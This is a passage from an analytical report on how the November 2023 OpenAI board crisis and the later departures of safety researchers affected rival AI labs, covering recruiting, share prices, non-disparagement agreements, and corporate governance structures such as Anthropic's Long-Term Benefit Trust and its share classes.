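OpenAI's customers were also looking for alternatives that weekend. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic, The Information reported on Monday, citing one person familiar with the situation. Others contacted Google Cloud and Cohere, a smaller developer that sells language models to businesses. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, set up a team to answer questions from OpenAI's customers, according to *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023). Charlie Dolan, the founder of DSQ Solutions,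 was considering a switch to Anthropic and Microsoft's cloud, and said he had chosen OpenAI for its "perceived stability".

The Information reported that the start-ups Cohere and Adept made new efforts to hire OpenAI's staff over the weekend, and that Google DeepMind received more résumés than usual from OpenAI employees. On Monday afternoon, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined Salesforce and asked applicants to write to him directly.

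Lazzaro (2023) reports in *Upended overnight, the red-hot generative AI market is suddenly up for grabs* that several others were recruiting in public by Tuesday. They included Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Jim Fan, a senior scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia. When someone teased Fan about poaching, he replied that there was "no better time to do so". Anthropic introduced a new model, Claude 2.1, that Tuesday. It could hardly have developed the model in four days, so the crisis affected at most the timing of the announcement.

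Few of these recruiters competed with OpenAI at the frontier. Salesforce and Nvidia did not, and Cohere, Adept and Inflection were much smaller. Among the frontier labs, Google DeepMind received applications and Anthropic received enquiries, but the reports do not show either making a public offer to OpenAI's staff. They may have recruited privately, as Lazzaro suspected many companies were doing. But the most openly opportunistic recruiting came from companies that had little reason to fear retaliation, or that wanted attention for their own AI products.

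Microsoft is harder to classify, because it was OpenAI's largest investor, its supplier of computing power and, increasingly, a competitor. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that if people were going to leave OpenAI, he wanted Microsoft to be "a choice for them". Lazzaro thought Nadella did not prefer this outcome, because Microsoft would have had to absorb hundreds of people and would have faced closer scrutiny from competition regulators. The offer protected Microsoft's investment however the dispute ended.

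AWS was still using the crisis to win customers a week after it ended. On November 28 it introduced Q, a business chatbot that could draw on models from several developers. AWS's chief executive, Adam Selipsky, told reporters that the previous ten days had shown why there would not be "one model to rule them all" (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI’s ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company’s rivals*). AWS had a particular reason to argue this because OpenAI's exclusive deal with Microsoft kept OpenAI's models off Amazon's cloud.

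### How many people and customers left

OpenAI said on November 29 that it had not lost a single employee or customer during the upheaval, according to CIO Dive. Altman made the same claim about employees in a message to staff, quoted in Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO*. Brockman and others who had resigned came back.

The claim about employees is fairly credible because hundreds of people inside the company could have contradicted it, and recruiters at other companies would have wanted to announce an important hire.

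The claim about customers is weaker. OpenAI made it about itself only 12 days after the dismissal, and businesses can take months to change suppliers. A customer could also start using Claude for some of its work without closing its OpenAI account. Customers who moved to Microsoft's cloud could still buy OpenAI's models there. Some customers were leaving anyway. According to reporting that Wahba cites, the investment bank Morgan Stanley had planned to shift to Microsoft's services well before the crisis.

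The figure of 100 customers counts enquiries, not lost contracts, and comes from one unnamed source. A careful purchasing manager would have called another supplier that weekend even with no intention of switching. Albergotti had noted on the first night that many customers already used other companies' models. The crisis may have led more customers to do so, which would show up as slower growth at OpenAI rather than as departures.

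The job offers may have helped to keep OpenAI together. Employees could threaten to resign at little risk because Microsoft had promised to hire them, and Benioff's offer gave them another option. Hetzner credits the threat to resign with ending the dispute. In the race model described earlier, a crisis at the leading lab makes the race more dangerous by narrowing its lead, but in this case the leader, OpenAI, kept its researchers and computers. The more lasting losses came in 2024, when several senior people left, which is why *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the results of the crisis as "far-reaching but slow-acting".

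### What share prices can show

Microsoft's shares fell 1.7% on the Friday and rose 2.1% on the Monday to close at a record $377.44, according to CNN (2023). That left them less than half a percent above Thursday's close. Investors seem to have worried first about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and then decided that hiring Altman would protect it. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought Microsoft was now in an even stronger position.

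Shares in Alphabet, the largest listed rival, did not appear to benefit from the crisis. They fell by roughly 1% on Friday and rose by slightly less than that on Monday. The board announced Altman's dismissal only about half an hour before the market closed on Friday, so most of that day's fall probably had other causes. But on Monday, the first full day of trading after the news, Alphabet gained less than Microsoft.

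Smaller AI companies did better. By midday on Monday, the software firm C3.ai was up nearly 8% and Palantir was up 4.7%, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Shares Hit Record High Amid Tumult Around OpenAI*. These gains more likely reflect relief across the industry than an expectation that these companies would take OpenAI's business, because they came after the news that Altman was going to Microsoft, which appeared to reassure investors about AI in general.

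These are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, ran event studies of other OpenAI news, including product launches and investments. The study found that the release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft, though Apple and Microsoft did gain when they built OpenAI's technology into their products. If ChatGPT's launch did not measurably move Alphabet's shares, a five-day dispute was unlikely to. These companies are so large and diverse that a real change in their AI prospects could easily fail to show up in their share prices. Anthropic and Cohere, which had more to gain, were not publicly listed.

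### Did the episode discredit safety-minded boards?

Some observers thought the crisis would discourage any board from using its power over a chief executive. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus wrote on November 19 that he felt "sick to his stomach" as investors tried to bring Altman back, according to Mollman's *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (2023). Experts quoted in the Associated Press's *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023) feared for OpenAI's attempt to govern itself ethically and wanted government rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) treats the reinstatement as evidence that governance arrangements open to pressure or capture are unsound.

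The outcome gives this argument some force. The board had full legal authority, a majority of independent directors who held no equity, and a written duty to put its mission first, but it could not make a dismissal last a week. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. Hetzner reports that observers considered Taylor and Summers friendlier to investors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told jurors in 2026 that she had been concerned because the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience.

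Others blamed how the directors handled the dismissal. Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre at UC Law San Francisco, told Fortune that "bad governance can destroy a company". Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly questioned whether the board meeting had been legal. Sutskever himself later called the process "rushed" and said the board was inexperienced.

The details support this criticism. The directors told Nadella only moments before the public announcement, offered employees no evidence, and had no permanent successor ready. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences his memo described, because it "didn't occur" to him. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. When executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied, by Sutskever's account, that destroying the company could be consistent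 with its mission. A nonprofit director could defend that position, but it was unlikely to persuade 770 employees who could lose their jobs and shares.

The two explanations lead to different advice for other boards. If the directors failed because they were unprepared, another board could investigate properly, brief its partners and find a successor before dismissing its chief executive. But preparation would not have removed the employees' financial interest in Altman's return, or Microsoft's ability to hire them all and supply the computing power they needed. We think better execution would have improved the board's chances without making success likely.

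Rivals' leaders said little to help decide between these views. Nadella welcomed the new directors as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance", which implies that the old board lacked these qualities. Selipsky used the crisis to argue against relying on one supplier. Neither said that boards should stay out of safety decisions. Investors already preferred secure founders before the crisis. Albergotti recalled that some venture capital firms had hesitated to invest in OpenAI because Altman owned no equity, and pointed out that most founders are harder to dismiss by surprise.

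Investors did not take control of OpenAI afterwards either. Meyer reported that the company planned to keep Microsoft and its venture capital backers off the enlarged board, and Microsoft's observer could not vote. This suggests that the main lesson was not that investors must be able to restrain a safety-minded board, since OpenAI would have been the obvious place to give them that power.

Evidence from two years later is just as ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 AI companies on the commitments in their published safety policies. Nine scored 10% or less on oversight of risk by a board committee, and most left the chief executive substantial discretion over whether to go ahead with a model. Deterrence could explain this, but so could most companies never having given their boards such a role. OpenAI shared the highest score, 90%, because its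 board can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI's board therefore had some of the strongest powers on paper, even after the most public failure of any company's board, but nobody knows whether its directors would use those powers against Altman.

The episode could deter few rival boards besides Anthropic's from dismissing a chief executive, because founders or a parent company controlled the other labs. Any effect at Anthropic would be hard to detect, since boards rarely announce that they decided against a dismissal.

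### Safety practice in the following six months

Between November 2023 and May 2024, no rival publicly linked a change in its safety practice to the crisis. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which studied the harms its products might cause, and the news came out the same weekend as the dispute at OpenAI. Lazzaro describes the breakup as part of a larger reorganisation that moved the staff to Meta's generative AI and infrastructure teams. Meta must have planned it before Altman's dismissal, so it is not evidence that the crisis led rivals to relax their safety practices.

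Google DeepMind published its first safety framework on May 17, 2024, six months after Altman's dismissal. The company did not give the crisis as a reason, and government pressure on AI companies is a more likely one. The British government had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, held two weeks before the dismissal. Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, companies at a second summit, in Seoul, promised to publish similar frameworks.

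The lack of a response is not very surprising, because OpenAI's directors had not identified any technical fault for a rival's engineers to check. The lessons for rivals were about boards, shares and employee loyalty, which concern a company's owners and lawyers more than its safety researchers.

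## Safety researchers leave OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Almost no staff left OpenAI during the dispute over Altman's dismissal, but its safety researchers began to leave a few months later. These departures gave rivals more to respond to than the dispute had, because rivals could now hire experienced researchers, and some of them said publicly what they thought OpenAI was doing wrong.

### The end of the Superalignment team

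OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who later voted to dismiss Altman, led the team. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that they resigned within hours of each other in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

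Leike publicly explained his resignation, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to people familiar with the team, it had never received the promised computing power. According to a summary by Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and the team's computing budget never came close to 20%.

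Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had also complained publicly about a shortage of computing power. The pledge of computing power was easy to put off because it covered four years and had no published schedule. The team lasted about ten months, so OpenAI may have planned to deliver most of it later. A structural commitment would have needed yearly amounts and someone with the authority to enforce them.

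More researchers left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI's spokesperson did not address the numbers but said the company was proud of its safety record.

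Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. He said the removal of safety-minded directors in November 2023 had "sealed the deal" for him, though he had already considered leaving. The boardroom crisis therefore probably hastened departures that also had other causes.

### Where the researchers went

The best-known leavers of 2024 took quite different paths.

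| Name | Role at OpenAI | Left | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May 2024 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a new AI lab, in June 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | May 2024 | Joined Anthropic to lead a new safety team |
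| John Schulman | Co-founder | August 2024 | Joined Anthropic, then left in February 2025 |
| Miles Brundage | Head of the AGI Readiness team | October 2024 | Independent policy research, then a nonprofit promoting safety audits |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | November 2024 | Joined Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Mira Murati |

Anthropic hired Leike before the end of May. Improve the News' *Former OpenAI Safety Lead Joins Rival Startup* gives two interpretations of the move, either that OpenAI had put commercial success ahead of safety or that it would continue its safety work with other people. The hire was opportunistic, because Anthropic took a senior researcher from a competitor in trouble, but also careful, because it gave him the same kind of safety work.

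Sutskever and Murati each founded a company, so a crisis that began with complaints about racing ended with more companies trying to build advanced AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each extra team makes the race more dangerous. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, said it would not sell anything until it had built a safe superintelligence, which should reduce the commercial pressure on it.

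Brundage and Kokotajlo chose to work outside the labs, partly because they wanted to publish more freely. Fortune (2024) links Brundage's difficulties with publishing to an earlier dispute, in which Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Kokotajlo spoke of a "chilling effect" on research about risk.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and Anthropic's response

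The clearest documented effect on a rival came from the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Vox revealed it on May 17, 2024, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). The agreement's non-disparagement clause barred them from criticising the company for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2024), Piper explained that anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For many employees, these shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

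OpenAI backed down within about a week. It said it would not take vested equity from people who refused to sign, removed the clause from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from it unless the company had made the same promise to them.

At first, outsiders could not tell how many former employees OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, pointed out that few former employees had publicly confirmed their release. Silence was hard to interpret because the agreement also prohibited people from mentioning it. The post therefore asked former employees who were free of the clause to say so, which would make continued silence more informative.

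At the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also used concealed non-disparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in early July that the company had "historically included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements" and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.

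McCandlish also said he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. But Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months there, published the terms of his agreement, which explicitly required both sides to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. When Habryka pressed him on this, McCandlish replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered such an agreement, according to *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*.

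Both companies' terms were secret, but the penalties were very different. An OpenAI employee who refused to sign could lose pay they had already earned. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied its clause to vested equity. This is consistent with the account of Nanda, who received a cash payment for signing, had no equity to lose, and could have refused. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him.

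The companies' remedies differed too. OpenAI released people from the clause unless it was mutual. Anthropic promised only not to enforce its clause over safety concerns, which could still leave former employees unsure whether they could criticise its management or lobbying. Nanda had to ask for a full release, which he received.

The dates support the idea that OpenAI's trouble prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic had used these clauses since at least 2022 and started to remove them 15 days after Vox published its article. That was about a month before Habryka's accusation, so Anthropic was not simply reacting to it. Most likely, Anthropic's managers saw the reaction to OpenAI's contracts and checked their own. OpenAI's embarrassment acted as a deterrent and made Anthropic more careful, but as far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic corrected little beyond the same practice.

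McCandlish did not give OpenAI's crisis as the reason, however, and the same former employees and forum readers would have pressed either company. Anthropic also kept quiet about the change until someone publicly accused it. Dropping a contract clause takes no computing power and delays no model, so a rival that quickly copies this kind of reform may still refuse one that would slow it down.

Anthropic made the change harder to reverse. In October 2024 it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to say that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

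### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four current employees, who signed anonymously. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Nanda, who had moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind. Nanda was then still bound by the secret clause he described a month later.

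The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. It also asked them not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first request was the most successful, since OpenAI had already conceded it and Anthropic followed. On the second, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline it had set up before the letter, and that October it published its policy on raising concerns. McCandlish mentioned in July that Anthropic had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the policy's October revision committed the company in writing to having one. Reports made through these channels go to people inside the company, but the signatories also wanted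 them to reach regulators and independent experts. Google DeepMind, the only other lab with signatories, apparently announced no change in response.

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they were on the safety team and had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

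OpenAI has not said what the information was or who received it, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) points out. Without those details, it is impossible to tell whether the researchers were warning about a danger or had first tried the company's own channels. Researchers at other labs who are thinking of taking a concern outside their company may still become more hesitant.

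### How many people move between labs

The departures of well-known people are a poor guide to how staff move overall. The best-known statistics come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data, including public profiles. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1, again in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic kept 80% of its employees through their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

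If SignalFire's ratios count moves without adjusting for company size, part of Anthropic's advantage comes from having been smaller. Suppose one lab has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each group move to the other lab in a year. Then 40 engineers move one way and 10 move the other, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally willing to move. Anthropic was also growing fast, so it had many jobs to offer.

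SignalFire did not separate safety researchers from other engineers, and it could not tell why anyone moved. An engineer may choose Anthropic for its safety practices, pay or prospects. People can also be slow to update their public profiles, or leave out short jobs. The figures predate Meta's expensive recruiting drive in the summer of 2025 and every crisis of 2026, so they cannot show whether those crises sped up moves to Anthropic. For 2026, the public evidence is mostly individual announcements. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, says only that several former OpenAI employees had already joined Anthropic.

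### The departures of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had disbanded three teams concerned with the long-term effects of AI. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI, ended when Brundage left in October 2024. In February 2026 the company broke up the seven-person Mission Alignment team, whose job was to promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

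Achiam resigned in July. Four days later, Gizmodo reported, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving too. OpenAI had just merged its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said the merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. It also reports critics' reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a launch.

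Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, also left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. But commercial executives were leaving at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer announced their departures that week. One of its sources described the wider turnover as an overdue removal of weak managers before a stock market listing. Demis Hassabis also stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind that week, according to Fortune (2026). A safety executive's departure that summer is therefore weak evidence of a dispute about safety if no reason was given.

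David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In the essay, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". He wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

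In *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), Robinson said that OpenAI's culture was broken and that he wanted labs to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI responded that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

By then Anthropic was losing safety researchers too. Joe Benton left its safety team in late August 2026 for METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "playing with our lives" (BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026)). *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly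 through luck. If Benton is right, moving to a more careful lab does not solve the main problem.

### Do recruits make rivals copy safety practices?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that many of the people Anthropic hires join because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, "other companies become much more interested in X" almost every time. Amodei regards this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which labs compete for talent by being more responsible.

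The idea is plausible because a few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a lab, and managers care a lot about losing them. But Amodei names no practice, company or date, so outsiders can't check whether a rival adopted a practice after candidates mentioned it. He also benefits from the claim, because it implies that Anthropic makes its competitors safer by competing with them for researchers.

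Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raises a different problem in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Candidates know that Anthropic hires for cultural fit, so they may praise a safeguard to get the job. The company they turn down then overestimates how much that safeguard matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. A useful safeguard helps even if a rival adopts it for a mistaken reason, but the rival may drop it after learning that pay mattered more, or may copy only the parts that candidates can see.

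When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly what was wrong, and several colleagues followed him out. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee that month, added Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August, and created the Mission Alignment team in September. Prospective recruits could see all of these changes, but nobody outside could tell whether safety researchers now received the computing power that Leike's team had lacked. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months. The board and the press were also demanding changes in 2024, so even the visible reforms may have had little to do with recruitment.

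The exit agreements also offer little support for Amodei's mechanism. Anthropic changed its contracts after the press embarrassed a competitor, and there is no sign that it was losing candidates over those contracts. A better test would need records of why candidates declined offers, along with drafts showing when the rival began work on the practice those candidates named. Only the labs have such records.

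### Strengthening one lab or weakening another

Safety researchers who move from OpenAI to Anthropic may do better work with more support, but their departure leaves OpenAI with fewer people to notice problems and object. Which effect is larger depends on how much they could have achieved at OpenAI.

When safety researchers move from one lab to another, the chance that at least one of the labs has a serious failure can rise. Suppose each lab's chance of a serious failure is 3 divided by the number of safety researchers it employs. Lab A has 30 researchers and a 10% risk, and lab B has 60 and a 5% risk, so the chance that at least one fails is 14.5%. Then 14 researchers move from A to B, which is the size of the fall that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI. Lab A's risk rises to about 19%, lab B's falls to about 4%, and the chance of at least one failure rises to 22%. Lab A's risk rises more than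 lab B's falls because lab A had fewer researchers to begin with.

The result changes if lab A was ignoring those 14 people. Its risk was then already about 19% while they worked there, and the combined risk was 22.8%. Their move lowers the combined risk slightly, to 22%. The formula is invented, but most ways of modelling diminishing returns would give a similar result, with the concentration of safety staff at one lab raising the combined risk unless the other lab was making very little use of them.

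The reports about the Superalignment team suggest that OpenAI was making poor use of at least some of its researchers. The team could not run large experiments without enough chips, so Leike could probably do more at Anthropic. That reasoning applies less to people like Heidecke, who ran the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether a model was dangerous. Someone in that position affects every launch, and a replacement needs time to learn the job. OpenAI's loss is smaller when research is published, because it can then use safety methods that Leike's team develops at Anthropic.

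Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants safety-minded researchers to leave all the frontier labs. In his October 8, 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also rejects each company's belief that only it will use self-improving AI morally and that it must therefore get there before its rivals.

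Bengio concedes that people inside the labs have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI and needs researchers. The governments of Canada and Germany recently promised it more than $200 million.

Researchers who leave for a nonprofit or an evaluator at least avoid strengthening one competitor against another. At METR, Benton can examine several companies' systems, although evaluators rely on those companies for access. But if the people most worried about safety all took Bengio's advice, the labs would keep building without them. Benton reports that many safety researchers stay for this reason, even though they fear taking part in enormous harm.

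Researchers may also have more influence over a lab while they can still threaten to leave than after they have left. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

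## How rivals set up and changed their corporate structures

Most of the directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats, but they showed other founders how quickly a board could remove a chief executive. Founders who took this as a warning could protect themselves by changing their companies' charters, share classes or voting agreements. These changes are easier to date than changes in attitude because companies must file many of them with state or federal authorities.

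### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI itself tried to change the structure that had made the dismissal possible. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the company first proposed a restructuring that would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in 2024.

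Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, was already suing the company. Former employees and several charities petitioned Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan. Fortune (2025) reported that some of them feared OpenAI would no longer be bound by its public mission when it built AI that outperformed humans.

In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of the plan. Its business would become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit's board would still control it. Altman said that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company".

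Delaware Attorney General Jennings let OpenAI's revised recapitalization plan go ahead on October 28, 2025. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, she aimed to put OpenAI's safety mission ahead of investors' financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and ensure it was treated fairly. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion.

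Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so in November 2023, but the attempt failed within five days, which on balance supports his point.

Musk's lawsuit did not undo the settlement. An advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims on May 18, 2026. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

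The 2024 plan would have weakened the board that dismissed Altman, but it would also have made OpenAI more attractive to investors, so it isn't clear from the plan alone what Altman had learned from the crisis. Rivals could learn from the dispute that a company that starts under a charity's control will struggle to leave it. They hardly needed the lesson, because Anthropic and xAI had both chosen a different corporate form before the crisis.

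### Public benefit status, and how xAI dropped it

Anthropic and xAI both began as public benefit corporations. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain to Ortutay what this status changes. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have had a legal duty to accept it even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

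Public benefit corporation status does not specify how much profit directors should give up, and the public cannot enforce it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a corporation's directors. A public benefit corporation can therefore neglect its mission for years if its shareholders don't object.

Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explains that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report on it. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The company had publicized the change so little that Fortune was still describing xAI as a public benefit corporation a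 year later.

The change came six months after Altman's dismissal, but xAI did not publicly connect the two. Musk controlled xAI and had little reason to fear its board. He may have worried more about lawsuits, though this is a guess. He was then suing OpenAI over its promises to the public and could see how a critic might sue him on similar grounds. The yearly reports would also have been a nuisance.

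### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders thought public benefit status was too weak on its own, so they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust holds a special Class T stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to grow in stages to a majority within four years. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

The founders also left a way to overrule the trust. Anthropic says that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power, but it gives no percentages. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) found no such override in the company's September 2026 charter, which allows the Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agrees. The override is therefore probably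 in the trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement by early October 2026, so outsiders could not tell how many shareholders would have to combine to remove the trust.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust before Altman's dismissal, although TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* could give the impression that the trust was a response to it. Anthropic wrote an early version into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the finished design on October 28, 2023, 20 days before the dismissal. Anthropic's founders may instead have learned from working at OpenAI until 2020.

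The trust has changed since then, mainly in its membership. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained of the original five. He served with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

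The trustees have also been slow to use their power. They could elect four of the seven directors, but one of the four resigned in May 2026 and they had not replaced him by October, according to loops. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

### The founders' share in Anthropic's 2026 filing

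Anthropic made a much larger change as it prepared to list on the stock market. Its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describe what each class does.

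| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees | Votes on certain protections |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost no votes |
| T | The trust | Election of most directors |

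The founders' share of the votes far exceeds their financial stake. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion between them. Lichtenberg reports that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly 10%. Their single Class F share raises their voting power to a majority, which issuing more stock cannot dilute. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

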